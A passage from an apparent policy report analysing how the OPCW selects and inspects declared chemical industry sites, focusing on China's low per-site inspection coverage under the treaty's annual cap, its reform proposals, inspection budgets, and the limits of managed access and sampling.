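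Changes made in January 2022 offer a partial test of whether clearer instructions help. The Secretariat published a revised handbook and its guidance on mismatches that month, and new international customs codes took effect for 47 of the most traded scheduled chemicals, which should make it easier for customs officers to recognise them. The share of larger trades with discrepancies barely changed, from 71% for 2019 to 70% for 2023.

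The result is disappointing for anyone who expects better guidance to solve the problem, though China could fairly reply that its main proposal has not been tried. The 2022 guidance mostly covers how governments should explain a mismatch after it happens, and it lets them keep national thresholds stricter than the treaty's. A single method for collecting the figures might help more.

China has reason to favour this explanation, because it declares more plants than any other state, and so has more entries to get wrong, and because blaming the rules shifts the burden of improvement to the Secretariat. Still, most of the known causes are innocent, and a deliberate scheme is unlikely to have caused hundreds of mismatches across 89 states. The published totals can't rule out a few deliberately false entries among them.

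### Looking for plants that nobody declared

Routine inspectors visit only declared sites. Even if the declarations at all 200 sites in 2024 had been perfect, the Secretariat could not have learned from them whether there were undeclared plants, and doubling the number of routine inspections would not have changed that.

The usual way to estimate how much a list is missing is to compare it with an independently compiled list. Suppose the Secretariat took 200 organic chemical factories from a commercial directory, confirmed that their output was above the threshold, and found 190 of them in the national declaration. It could then estimate that about 5% of such factories were missing. Outside researchers can't do this, because the national lists are confidential. The industry chapters of the OPCW review describe no routine comparison of this kind, whether with directories, company websites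 or satellite images.

Trade data are the closest thing the Secretariat has to a second list against which to check declarations. If one state declares that it imported 500 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical from a country that has declared no producer, the exporting country may have an undeclared plant. A trader there may instead have bought the chemical abroad and resold it, so the Secretariat would have to ask which explanation is correct.

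This clue does not help with most of the world's declared plants, because 4,617 of the 5,502 declared facilities are OCPFs, and governments do not have to report trade in their unlisted products. Even for Schedule 3 chemicals, trade by countries with no declared plants is common and usually lawful. States declared Schedule 3 trade involving 124 countries for 2023, but only 80 states had declared any facility by the end of 2024. More than forty countries therefore buy or sell these chemicals without having declared a plant. Most probably only buy them, and they have no plants to declare because the Schedule 3 thresholds cover only production.

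Inspectors can learn a little more from chemical samples than from paperwork, because a sample from a declared site can reveal a scheduled chemical that the government did not mention. But they took samples at only six of the 200 sites in 2024.

The Secretariat relies mostly on helping governments find what they must declare. It publishes a database of more than 35,000 scheduled chemicals, supplies software for preparing declarations, and meets National Authorities that ask for advice. These measures help governments that want to make complete declarations, but they do nothing to reveal a plant that a government wants to hide.

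Weak national laws hinder declarations even when governments are willing to make them, because a company with no legal duty to report can ignore a letter from the National Authority. By late 2022, 158 states had passed laws to carry out the treaty, but only 122 had laws covering all the initial measures the OPCW looks for. The OPCW warned that gaps in the law "inevitably" raise the risk of incomplete declarations.

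The OPCW's Director-General asked the Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, for methods that could help states make sure they had identified every declarable site. A working group of the board reported in June 2015. In 2023 the Secretariat wrote that member states had discussed several of the group's topics and recommendations "at great length" and that it would support them as they tried to reach decisions.

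One piece of evidence suggests that the lists respond to changes in industry. Demand for phosphorus-based flame retardants has grown because of health and environmental worries about older products. According to China, sites that handle the Schedule 2 chemicals concerned now make up 60–70% of all declared Schedule 2 facilities. The number of inspectable Schedule 2 sites has risen by more than 40% since 1997. Governments have clearly added new plants as the market expanded, but outsiders cannot tell how many they missed.

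The industry chapters of the 2023 review and the 2024 annual report do not mention any civilian plant that a government omitted from its declaration and someone else later found. This is weak reassurance, because if the Secretariat or another state found one, the government could quietly correct its declaration, and confidentiality would normally keep the episode from the public. The well-documented omissions concern weapons programmes, such as Syria's. According to the monitoring group SNHR, Syria's new authorities added facilities to the country's declaration in June 2026.

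States that suspect another state of leaving a plant out of its declaration also have reasons to keep the matter private, since a public accusation could reveal an intelligence source or damage relations. Some have raised compliance concerns directly with the other government. States can also ask the Executive Council to obtain an explanation, but by October 2022, after twenty-five years of the treaty, none had.

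## How sites are chosen for inspection and how much of China's industry is covered

A declared plant's chance of being inspected depends heavily on its category. The table uses OPCW figures for 2024. The last column shows how long inspectors would take to visit every site once at that year's pace.

| Category | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Share inspected | Years to reach every site |
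|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 2.5 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 5.5 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 37 |
| Other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 32 |

These are world averages. For the last two categories, which include nearly all of China's declared sites, the treaty also limits how many visits one country can receive in a year.

### Risk for Schedule 2, a weighted draw for the rest

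The Secretariat chooses Schedule 2 sites by risk. After a first inspection, it decides how soon to return by considering the chemical, the plant and the work done there. No site may receive more than two inspections a year, but the treaty sets no limit per country.

As a result, China's Schedule 2 sites seem to be inspected about as often as those in other countries. Inspectors visited them seven times in 2015, according to China's implementation report for that year. China had just declared 38 such sites, so the rate was about 18%, the same as the world rate in 2024.

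The Secretariat chooses Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs for inspection by weighted random draw. The treaty lists three factors that should affect an OCPF's odds of selection: a fair geographical spread, what the Secretariat knows about the site, and proposals from member states. The members have never agreed how to use the third, so the Secretariat leaves it out. It has called its method interim since 2007. An agreement might have let a government mildly suspicious of a declared plant raise the odds of an inspection without accusing anyone in public.

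Until 2007 the Secretariat first picked a country, giving each the same chance, and then picked a site within it, according to *Data Analytics and the CWC*, a 2015 presentation by the OPCW officials Gulay and Forman. A country with one plant was therefore as likely to be picked as China. Since 2008 the Secretariat has drawn sites directly, and since 2012 it has used the version of this method described in the OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011).

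That version starts with a relevance score, called A15, for each OCPF. The Secretariat calculates it by multiplying five numbers taken from the government's declaration or from inspection records.

| What counts | Number used |
|---|---|
| Plants on the site that make unlisted organic chemicals | The number of plants, raised to the power 1.5 |
| Yearly output | 3 for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes; 1 for anything smaller or larger |
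| Type of product | 1, 3 or 7, depending on the product group |
| Phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 7 if any plant makes a chemical containing them; otherwise 1 |
| Last inspection | 1 if there was none in the past ten years; otherwise the years since then, divided by ten |

The largest producers probably score low on output because many of them make a single product in equipment that would be hard to convert.

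Suppose a dye factory has four plants, makes 5,000 tonnes a year and has never been inspected. Its score is 8 × 3 × 1 × 1 × 1, or 24. A weedkiller factory of the same size, whose product contains phosphorus, scores 8 × 3 × 7 × 7 × 1, or 1,176. If inspectors had visited the weedkiller factory three years earlier, its score would be about 353.

Wrong product codes and plant counts, two of the most common errors in declarations, directly change this score. If the weedkiller factory's managers counted its four plants as two and entered the code for dyes, its score would fall from 1,176 to about 59. A government that wanted to keep inspectors away from a declared site could make the same errors on purpose.

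### Three pools and a second chance

The Secretariat next divides each country's never-inspected OCPFs into thirds by score. The top thirds from all countries form pool A, the middle thirds pool B and the bottom thirds pool C. Already inspected sites go into pool D.

It sets aside part of the year's visits for pool D. That share was 5% until 2011 and had risen to 20% by 2015, when 34 of the 169 planned OCPF visits were repeats. Of the remaining visits, 85% go to pool A, 10% to pool B and 5% to pool C. Because pool C gets some visits, no operator can be sure it won't be inspected.

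Some sites belong to more than one category. Since 2014, the Secretariat has treated such a site as already inspected if inspectors have visited it under any category, which lowers its chance of another visit.

Before the draw, staff check the data, run several simulations and ask governments about anything that looks wrong. They then freeze the data, and the Director-General runs the program that picks the sites. Inspected governments influence the selection through their earlier declarations, but Gulay and Forman describe no role for them in the draw itself.

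The pools push inspectors towards the more relevant sites. In the plan for 2022, sites that scored 100 or more made up 22% of inspectable OCPFs but 40% of visits, according to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023). The Secretariat based this analysis on a full plan of 162 visits, although the budget paid for only 110. Its simulations in 2011 had predicted that these sites would receive 54% of visits. One likely reason for the shortfall is that inspectors have since visited many high-scoring sites, which moved those sites into pool D.

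Within a pool, however, a site's score hardly affects its chance of selection. The Secretariat concluded this itself, and its figures for pool A in 2022 support it.

| Score | Share of sites in pool A | Share of planned visits to pool A |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 14% | 25% |
| 10 to 99 | 49% | 33% |
| 100 or more | 37% | 42% |

The least relevant sites received more than their share of visits. The formula for the draw explains much of this. Within each pool, a country gets geographical points equal to one plus half the square root of its number of sites, and technical points equal to one plus half the square root of its sites' combined scores. Its chance in each draw is the average of its share of all the geographical points and its share of all the technical points. The formula splits the geographical part of that chance equally among the country's sites, regardless of score, and the technical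 part in proportion to their scores.

The square roots strongly favour small countries. The table compares an invented small country, which has one site of little relevance in pool A, with a large one that has 324 highly relevant sites in that pool.

| | Small country: one site, score 4 | Large country: 324 sites, score 400 each |
|---|---|---|
| Country's geographical points | 1.5 | 10 |
| Country's technical points | 2 | 181 |
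| Geographical points per site | 1.5 | 0.03 |
| Technical points per site | 2 | 0.56 |

On both counts, the less relevant site is more likely to be inspected than any one of the relevant sites. This is partly deliberate, since the treaty calls for a fair geographical spread and a draw based on relevance alone would send most inspectors to a handful of countries. But it also makes each plant in a country as large as China less likely to be chosen, even before any limit applies.

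### At most 20 visits a year

Paragraph 13 of Part IX of the Verification Annex limits the combined number of Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections that a country can receive in a calendar year. According to the OPCW's 2011 description of the method, the limit is three plus 5% of the country's declared Schedule 3 and OCPF sites, or 20, whichever is lower.

The two figures are equal at 340 sites, since 5% of 340 is 17. Declaring more sites than that does not make a country liable to any more inspections.

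| Declared Schedule 3 and OCPF sites | Three plus 5% | Most visits allowed | Share of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 20% |
| 100 | 8 | 8 | 8% |
| 340 | 20 | 20 | 5.9% |
| 1,387 (China, for 2014) | 72 | 20 | 1.4% |

In ten years, at the maximum rate and with no repeat visits, inspectors could visit 80 of the 100 sites in the second row. In China, they could visit 200 of 1,387 sites, or about 14%.

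Most countries don't receive their maximum, so the real gap is often smaller. The plan for 2022 scheduled two to nine visits for each country with 105 to 160 OCPFs. A country with 130 sites and two visits would have had about the same coverage as China.

China reached its limit in the two years for which it has published a full breakdown. It received 11 Schedule 3 inspections and nine OCPF inspections in 2015, and seven and 13 in 2016. Both years add up to exactly 20, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

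When the draw picks more sites in a country than the limit allows, the Secretariat gives the surplus visits to other countries. In its figures for 2022, the number of sites drawn in each country matched the number of inspectable sites there almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98. After the Secretariat applied the limit, the correlation fell to 0.89. Asian countries had 59% of the world's inspectable OCPFs but were due to receive 51% of the visits.

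The limit applies regardless of who owns the plants or what kind of government a country has. A privately owned industry of the same size would get the same protection from it, and a small state-led economy gets no special protection.

### China's share of sites and of visits

China often points out that it receives more inspections than any other country. By the end of 2024 it had received 508 at civilian industrial sites and was the first country to pass 500, according to the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). The total at the end of 2015 was 329, not counting visits connected with chemical weapons that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War.

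The number of inspections and China's claim to have had the most inspections can both be correct even if each Chinese plant is unusually unlikely to be inspected. The fairest test is to compare China's share of inspections with its share of sites at about the same time.

| Period | Inspections counted | In China | Worldwide | China's share of inspections | China's share of sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
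| 2015 | OCPFs only | 9 | 169 | 5% | 28% |
| 2018–2022 | All industry | 75 | 804 | 9% | 28% |

The share of sites in the first row is the 1,211 OCPFs that China declared for 2014 divided by the 4,278 that the Secretariat counted as open to inspection for its 2015 selection. A few of the Chinese sites may have been below the inspection threshold, so the true share could be slightly lower. The second row uses China's declaration for 2022. It covers five years, and the pandemic reduced inspections everywhere in the last three.

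In 2015, inspectors visited 0.7% of China's OCPFs and 5.2% of those in the rest of the world, so an OCPF outside China was about seven times as likely to be inspected. The gap must have been narrower in 2016, when China received 13 OCPF inspections, up from nine.

The difference between those two years comes from Schedule 3 inspections. Each one in China takes up one of the 20 places, and in 2015 they took more than half. This is a poor use of places if the aim is to find plants that could make weapons, because the OPCW has concluded from its inspections that Schedule 3 sites are usually hard to convert to making other listed chemicals, while some OCPFs are flexible enough to make a wide range of products.

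China's overall share of inspections is higher when Schedule 2 sites are included, because the limit of 20 doesn't apply to them. In 2015 China received 27 of the world's 241 industry inspections, or 11%. Its long-run share is also a little over a tenth.

Low coverage matters less if inspectors only need to deter cheating. A 1% chance of a visit each year may still deter a plant manager, especially if exposure would embarrass the government. But a government that planned to misuse one of its own declared OCPFs could hide it among more than a thousand others and reasonably expect it to go many years without a visit.

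### Sites that no inspector has visited

The annual limit has left a growing imbalance between countries. In its 2023 review of the treaty, the OPCW reported that, because of the limit, all the inspectable Schedule 3 sites not yet inspected were in a single country. It did not name the country, but it is almost certainly China, which reached its limit in both 2015 and 2016 and had declared 176 Schedule 3 sites for 2014. The current world total is 400.

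Elsewhere, inspectors were running out of new Schedule 3 sites and returning to ones they had already visited. Repeat visits rose from 47% of budgeted Schedule 3 inspections in 2018 to 70% by 2022. Inspectors were visiting some of these sites more often than Schedule 2 sites, which handle more dangerous chemicals. Member states responded by cutting Schedule 3 inspections from 19 to 10 a year, beginning in 2022. The cut may also have freed some of China's 20 places for OCPFs.

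The same is happening with OCPFs. By 2020, inspectors had visited every declared OCPF in 27 countries, and the Secretariat expected another 20 countries to join them within a few years. It calls this a "tipping point", which would leave only about 30 countries with uninspected OCPFs. Those countries would reach their annual inspection limits more often, while countries with no uninspected sites left might rarely be inspected.

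In its later report on the draw, the Secretariat said uninspected OCPFs would become even more concentrated in a few countries. Three-quarters of the 79 countries with inspectable OCPFs had few or no uninspected ones left, and 15 more would soon be in the same position, leaving only four or five with large numbers of uninspected sites.

Five countries limited to 20 visits each could receive at most 100 Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections a year in total. The 2021 budget provided for 181. If states budgeted for that many again, at least 81 would have to take place in other countries, where inspectors had already seen nearly every site.

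China probably has about a thousand uninspected OCPFs. In the 2022 selection, four countries each had between 50 and 350 uninspected OCPFs in each of the three pools. Only China declares enough OCPFs to have been at the top of that range, which would mean about 1,050 uninspected sites across the three pools. Inspecting them all would take more than 50 years even if all 20 visits each year went to OCPFs not yet inspected, and about 80 years at the 2016 rate of 13 a year.

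### What China wants to change

China proposed several changes to how sites are selected in its 2023 position paper. It wants the Secretariat to make fewer repeat visits to plants that handle the phosphorus-based flame retardants listed in part B of Schedule 2. These plants now dominate the Schedule 2 list. China argues that their products have become ordinary civilian goods and that visiting them has added to a backlog of Schedule 2 inspections.

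This argument has some merit. The Secretariat would probably learn more from visiting a newer site than from returning to a flame-retardant plant that has passed several inspections and changed little. But a chemical does not become harder to misuse because more factories make it. This class of chemicals is on Schedule 2 because its members contain a phosphorus-carbon bond also found in the nerve agent sarin, and some of them can be used to make it. Schedule 2 is also the only large category with no limit on inspections per country, so reducing visits there would be one of the few changes that could noticeably reduce inspections in China.

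China wants the Secretariat to treat a fair geographical spread as the main factor in the draw for OCPF inspections. The treaty lists this factor first, but the Secretariat gives it the same weight as relevance. Giving it more weight would move visits towards countries with few plants. China might still receive 20 visits, because the draw already picks more of its plants than the limit allows and the surplus visits go to other countries. If the change were large enough to bring China below 20 visits, its coverage, already the lowest in the system, would fall further.

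To address the tipping point, China proposed that the Secretariat return a site to the uninspected group once a certain number of years had passed since its first inspection. China did not specify the number. It cited a guideline that states adopted in 2011, under which no country should go more than about eight years between industry inspections. The OPCW acknowledged in 2023 that it had not met this guideline.

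There are good reasons for this proposal. A factory inspected in 2003 may have new owners, new reactors and new products, so the old report is of little use now. The change would also keep inspectors going to countries that might otherwise drop out of the system. The drawback is that a plant already inspected once would be considered for inspection on equal terms with Chinese plants that have never been inspected.

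China also suggested concentrating repeat visits on sites where inspectors had found an uncertainty or an issue needing further attention, and on sites whose output or number of plants had changed a lot. This is the easiest of its proposals to defend, because it would use what inspectors have already learned. Inspectors recorded issues needing further attention in 11 of the 200 inspections in 2024, so the list of sites with such issues would be short.

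The limit of 20 is a bigger reason for China's low coverage than the details of the draw, and the paper does not propose raising it.

In closed consultations in 2024, member states discussed Schedule 2 selection, risk assessment and the performance of the OCPF draw. The OPCW's annual report lists these topics but not what any government argued. In public, India and Britain have focused on the total number of inspections.

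### How many inspections states will pay for

Member states set the number of industry inspections when they approve the OPCW's budget. They raised it from 219 in 2012 to 229 in 2013 and 241 in 2014, where it stayed until the pandemic.

| Year | Inspections approved | Inspections carried out |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | 241 a year | 241 a year |
| 2020 | 241 | 82 |
| 2021 | 241 | 80 |
| 2022 | 180 | 160 |
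| 2023 | 200 | 196 |
| 2024 | 200 | 200 |
| 2025 | 200 | 200 |
| 2026 | 210 | Not yet reported |
| 2027 | 241 | – |

The figures for 2026 and 2027 come from the budget decision that states adopted in November 2025 (OPCW, 2025). The 2022 reduction was meant to be temporary, but on this timetable it will have lasted five years.

India wanted a faster return to 241 inspections a year. In October 2025 it argued that the OPCW could afford that number in 2026 without increasing its budget in cash terms. After India lost that argument, its *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025) urged the Secretariat to make sure that all 241 take place in 2027. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) also supports a return to 241.

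Increasing the total number of inspections would do little for coverage in China. Once China reaches its limit of 20 Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections, any further ones must go to other countries, so only extra Schedule 2 inspections could add to China's total. The additional inspections would still be useful elsewhere, particularly in countries that have uninspected sites but rarely reach their limits.

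In March 2026 the OPCW's Director-General warned that rising travel costs, poor security and restrictions in several countries might prevent the organisation from completing the inspections that states had approved for that year (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026).

Money then became the more urgent problem. On 23 November 2026 a new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget. The main cause was unpaid American contributions, according to Deutsch's Reuters report, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). Dallafior said the OPCW would have to suspend planned operations from 1 December and review its plans for 2027 unless overdue payments arrived soon, according to *Finances in Trouble, Some Work May Stop from 1 December* (2026), by the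 Russian state news agency Sputnik.

The figure of 241 for 2027 may change. States approved the 2027 budget only provisionally, and the Executive Council took a decision on a new draft on 7 October 2026, according to the catalogue in the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents*.

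## What inspectors may see and what they have found

For most sites it has picked, the Secretariat must warn the government at least five days before the inspectors arrive, and they may then work there for up to 24 hours. Schedule 1 and 2 sites get less notice and longer visits.

| Category | Minimum notice | Longest inspection | Records normally checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 24 hours before the team enters the country | No fixed limit | Past three years |
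| Schedule 2 | 48 hours before it reaches the site | 96 hours | Past three years |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours before it reaches the site | 24 hours | Past year |
| Other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) | 120 hours before it reaches the site | 24 hours | Past year |

The last column comes from *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the UK government's guide for British firms. Inspectors also look at records for the current year up to the day of the visit. They can stay longer if the host agrees. The United States gets 72 hours' notice of the first inspection of a new Schedule 1 facility, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 1 to Part 716* (2021).

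### From the airport to the factory gate

The inspection notice gives the site, the arrival time and the names of the inspectors, and the government must acknowledge it within an hour. A state may reject any inspector in advance without giving a reason, but it can't remove one from a team after the notice arrives. These general rules are in Part II of the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

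The team enters through an airport designated by the host government, which must get the team to the site within 12 hours. Britain has designated six airports. India uses only Delhi, even for inspections of factories in the far south. Officials at the airport check the inspectors' passports, written instructions and equipment, and can turn away any device that isn't on the approved list.

Government escorts then stay with the inspectors. Britain normally sends two energy department officials and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down. India sends an advance team to help the factory prepare its opening presentation, according to *Verification*, from India's National Authority for the CWC. The authority's training manual requires escorts to make sure the inspection goes smoothly and to protect the factory's confidential information and interests, two duties that can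 conflict.

Inspectors may interview any employee, but only with a government representative in the room. The representative can object to a question as irrelevant. If the team leader insists, the question goes to the government in writing. At a state-owned plant, a worker who wanted to reveal something would have to do so in front of an official of the state that employs them.

### A day at the plant

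Teams of two inspectors now carry out the vast majority of visits outside Schedule 1. Managers start the day with a briefing that may last up to three hours, though the British guide says one hour is usually enough. Inspectors need the briefing because they arrive knowing little about how the factory works.

The inspectors then tour the site and agree a plan with the hosts. British firms should expect them to ask to see control rooms, laboratories, warehouses, waste treatment, disused plants and the first-aid room. Some of these places could contain signs of weapons work. Nerve agents are dangerous to make, so a producer would probably need unusually good ventilation, air filters and vapour detectors, and would want antidotes close by. The guide tells firms to have details of all these ready, including the medicines they stock and their first-aiders' qualifications.

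After the tour, inspectors review the site's records. At sites with scheduled chemicals, they try to account for all the material in what the guide calls a mass balance. Suppose a site began the year with 5 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical and bought another 60. It used 50 tonnes, sold 6, disposed of 1 as waste and had 6 left at the end of December. Its records would then account for 63 of the 65 tonnes. The inspectors would ask about the missing 2 tonnes, which could be explained by evaporation, a faulty gauge or diversion to a weapons maker.

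At an "other chemical production facility" (OCPF), inspectors check only the previous year's total output and basic declaration entries such as the number of plants. A factory could send some of an unlisted product to a weapons laboratory, and its declared total would still be correct. The Indian manual describes an OCPF inspection as "usually in the nature of a site tour".

### From draft findings to a final report

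Within 24 hours of finishing, the team gives its hosts a written draft of its findings. The company and its government can point out mistakes and ask the team to remove sensitive business information. The team leader signs the agreed version, and a government representative countersigns to show that the state has seen it. British officials then check that the inspectors have wiped their hard drives and are taking no documents without the site's consent.

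The inspectors have ten days to write the final report. It goes to the inspected government for comment and must reach the Director-General within 30 days of the inspection. The report must describe how well the government cooperated, and inspectors who disagree with their colleagues can attach their own observations.

The Secretariat sorts problems into three grades.

| Grade | Typical problem | What follows |
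|---|---|---|
| Further information | Wrong owner, product code or number of plants | The site corrects its next declaration |
| Issue requiring further attention | An undeclared plant on the site, an undeclared scheduled chemical, or output figures that are badly wrong | The government corrects the declaration and files it again |
| Uncertainty | Missing records prevent a mass balance, or inspectors see too little to rule out Schedule 1 production | The Director-General asks the government to explain, and tells the Executive Council if doubts remain |

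The Secretariat assigns the two more serious grades in The Hague while it prepares the final report. Inspectors don't assign them at the factory, although the team leader may tell the hosts informally what to expect.

### The declared plant and the building next door

The treaty's general rules give inspectors "unimpeded access" to the site and let them look at any records they consider relevant. Where the rules for a particular category differ, the category rules take precedence, and for most declared sites they are much narrower. The table summarises the category rules from the OPCW's treaty text.

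| | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | OCPFs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared plants | Main focus of the inspection | Main focus of the inspection | Main focus, but the host may restrict what inspectors see |
| Rest of the site | Host must grant access on request, within agreed limits | As far as the host agrees | As far as the host agrees |
| Records | Host must provide them as appropriate | If both sides agree they would help | If both sides agree they would help |
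| Samples | Inspectors "shall" take them | Inspectors may take them | Inspectors may take them |
| Analysis elsewhere | If the team thinks it necessary | Only with the host's consent | Only with the host's consent |

Suppose a company makes weedkiller in two declared buildings on a site with twenty. Inspectors can enter those two. If they see a surprisingly large air filter on the roof of a locked building next door, they must first raise it as an ambiguity and then negotiate how much they may see. If the host won't let them in, they can ask for a photograph of the building and record the unanswered question in their report.

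The difference exists because a government accepts inspection of a plant when it declares it. The other eighteen buildings may contain unrelated products and secrets, and companies would have resisted a treaty that opened all of them to foreign inspectors. But inspectors therefore have the weakest rights where a cheat would prefer to work.

British practice gives inspectors more access than the treaty requires. The guide tells companies that inspectors should have full access to the areas they want to see, subject to confidentiality, even if this means unlocking buildings. A government that kept strictly to the treaty's wording could give an OCPF team much less access.

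China's *Position Paper* (2008) argued that inspections should become less intense from Schedule 1 to Schedule 3, and that OCPFs pose the lowest risk. This ranking is reasonable if risk depends on the chemicals at a site today, but less convincing if it depends on the equipment, given how adaptable some OCPFs are.

### Protecting secrets through managed access

A host that restricts what inspectors see must follow rules called managed access. It may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers or, in exceptional cases, admit only one inspector to an area. It may also limit chemical tests to checking for listed chemicals or their breakdown products, which keeps the rest of a recipe secret.

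Another method is to let inspectors choose a sample of rooms. If a building has 40 rooms and inspectors may enter any eight, the host can't know which eight to clean up. But if one room contained an illegal reactor and the inspectors had no information about where it was, they would have only a 20% chance of finding it.

The host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is innocent. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look in from the doorway. The British guide advises companies to use these measures sparingly, because routine use will make inspectors suspicious and lead to more questions.

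The rules on evidence also protect company secrets. The host's staff take any photographs, and each side keeps a copy. Inspectors may collect only information they need for the inspection, and under the British guide, the plant can agree the report's level of secrecy. These safeguards probably make companies more willing to cooperate. They also mean the host handles much of the evidence before the inspectors do.

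### Samples

A chemical sample is harder to manipulate than a ledger, and it can sometimes show that a scheduled chemical was present even after the chemical has broken down.

By May 2003, six years after the Convention came into force, inspectors had not officially collected a sample at any site, according to S&TR (2003), the magazine of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The OPCW announced an eighteen-month sampling trial at Schedule 2 sites, starting in July 2006. Since then, inspectors have sampled at an average of about ten Schedule 2 sites a year, and since 2012 at a few Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs.

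The host's staff normally take the samples while the inspectors watch, and the host may keep a duplicate. The inspectors usually analyse the samples on site with their own equipment, for which the British guide recommends a laboratory of about 20 square metres. Two extra inspectors usually join the team. British officials start arranging transport for the equipment as soon as they receive the notice, so the host knows in advance that samples will be taken.

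Sampling is the check that depends least on the host's honesty, and one of the rarest. The OPCW called it "objective and powerful" in its 2023 review and expected to return to routine use that year, after the pandemic, but inspectors sampled at only six sites in 2024. The review mentions the cost of sampling and the burden on companies, and the Secretariat was looking for simpler equipment.

### American limits on inspectors

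The United States sets some of the most explicit limits on inspectors. When the US Senate approved the Convention in 1997, it made it a condition that no sample taken in the United States could go to a foreign laboratory. The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets rules for routine and challenge inspections and allows the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

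The sample rule is consistent with the treaty at Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, where any state can refuse to let samples leave for analysis. At Schedule 2 sites, the treaty leaves that decision to the inspectors. It also requires at least two approved laboratories, chosen by the Director-General, to analyse any sample that leaves the site. Livermore had passed the OPCW's tests by 2003, so the United States can offer laboratories of its own, but other governments would then have to trust those laboratories to analyse samples from American sites.

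In routine inspections this seldom matters, because the analysis usually takes place on site. The president's power to refuse an inspection is harder to reconcile with the treaty. A state may cover equipment and restrict access to protect national security, but it may not use this right to hide a violation. In a challenge inspection, it must let the team onto the site and, where it restricts access, find other ways to answer the accusation. No state has requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows whether a president would use the power.

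These restrictions suggest that wariness of inspectors is not limited to state-led economies. They would also make it harder for the United States to object if China or Iran claimed the same right.

### The record in China and India

Travel rules can stop inspections even when no site refuses entry. In early 2022 China and the Secretariat agreed on a temporary arrangement for inspections during the pandemic, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. That year China received 14 Schedule 2 inspections and one Schedule 1 inspection, so it received none at its Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, which make up nearly all of its list.

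India reopened faster. Its National Authority counted 15 OCPF and two Schedule 3 inspections in 2022, after no OCPF inspections in 2021. From 2018 to 2022, India had 83 industry inspections and China had 75, although China's chemical industry is much larger.

China received 15 inspections in 2022 and 60 from 2018 to 2021. It received 27 in 2015, so 60 is roughly what it would receive in two normal years, which suggests it probably had very few in 2020 and 2021. Giving priority to the riskier Schedule 2 sites was sensible. China says inspections returned to their normal level at the beginning of 2023.

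The interruption lasted longer at the sites in China where Japan is destroying chemical weapons it abandoned. Destruction resumed in 2021, and China helped Japanese staff enter the country, but the work continued for almost two years without visits from inspectors. The OPCW blamed COVID-19 restrictions. China received one inspection online in October 2022 and the first in person in April 2023.

China also says that frequent inspections over such a wide area are hard to organise. One remedy is to combine inspections of several factories in one trip. The Secretariat now routinely combines two, and during the pandemic some countries accepted three or four in two weeks. China's industry ministry announced some of its 2026 inspections in groups of three companies from neighbouring provinces, which would fit this practice. A large country can also change its points of entry with 30 days' notice,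 which could keep a remote factory within the 12-hour travel limit.

Inspectors get into at least one Chinese military site. In June 2019 the OPCW made what China calls a technical visit to the small Schedule 1 facility at the Institute of Chemical Defence. China gives neither the purpose nor the result of the visit. The treaty requires regular inspections of such facilities anyway, to check that the state has correctly declared the Schedule 1 chemicals it makes there and stays within the one-tonne limit. The treaty also limits each reactor to 100 litres. The visit is evidence that military ownership need not prevent inspection once a state has declared a site, but it doesn't show whether inspectors could get into undeclared military sites.

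### Refusals and disputes

Inspection reports are confidential, so outsiders can't easily trace disputes in any country, including Russia and Iran. A two-hour wait at a locked door, or a manager's refusal to answer a question, would leave no public trace. The clearest public sign of a dispute would be a formal uncertainty, which should follow if a host kept inspectors from ruling out Schedule 1 production. By October 2022, the Secretariat had reported no such uncertainty at any Schedule 3 site or OCPF worldwide. Hosts at those sites must therefore have shown inspectors enough to rule it out, or settled any dispute before it became a formal finding.

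Penalties for obstructing inspections are useful mainly against companies, and would help little if the government itself wanted to keep inspectors out. In India, refusing, delaying or obstructing an inspection is an offence. In Britain, a firm that denies inspectors sufficient access can face prosecution.

### Two readings of a clean record

By 14 October 2022, the Secretariat had carried out 2,466 OCPF inspections and 521 Schedule 3 inspections since the Convention came into force, and had reported no uncertainties from any of them. For the more dangerous categories, the OPCW's statement covers only the period since the 2018 review conference. In that time, it reported no uncertainties from 55 Schedule 1 inspections or any Schedule 2 inspection.

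The statement therefore leaves out 290 earlier Schedule 1 inspections and all Schedule 2 inspections before the 2018 conference. The omission does not mean those inspections went badly. The British guide calls uncertainties "very rare", which does not rule out a few.

The simplest explanation is that declared industry complies. A dye company has customers to serve and little reason to make nerve agents. Inspectors are also clearly checking at least some details, because they find many wrong addresses and plant counts at Schedule 3 sites.

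But managers have no reason to hide a wrong address. Someone making a weapon would hide the work, and would have five days to prepare for an inspection. The two inspectors could stay for one day, would probably take no samples and might need permission to see the records. On this reading, the inspections are too limited to find a serious violation.

The clean record is also less impressive than it sounds because of how an uncertainty is defined. An uncertainty mostly means that the host failed to provide enough records or access, so a careful cheat with consistent books and a tidy factory would not receive one. If inspectors find an undeclared plant on a declared site, the British guide puts this in the middle grade, as an issue requiring further attention.

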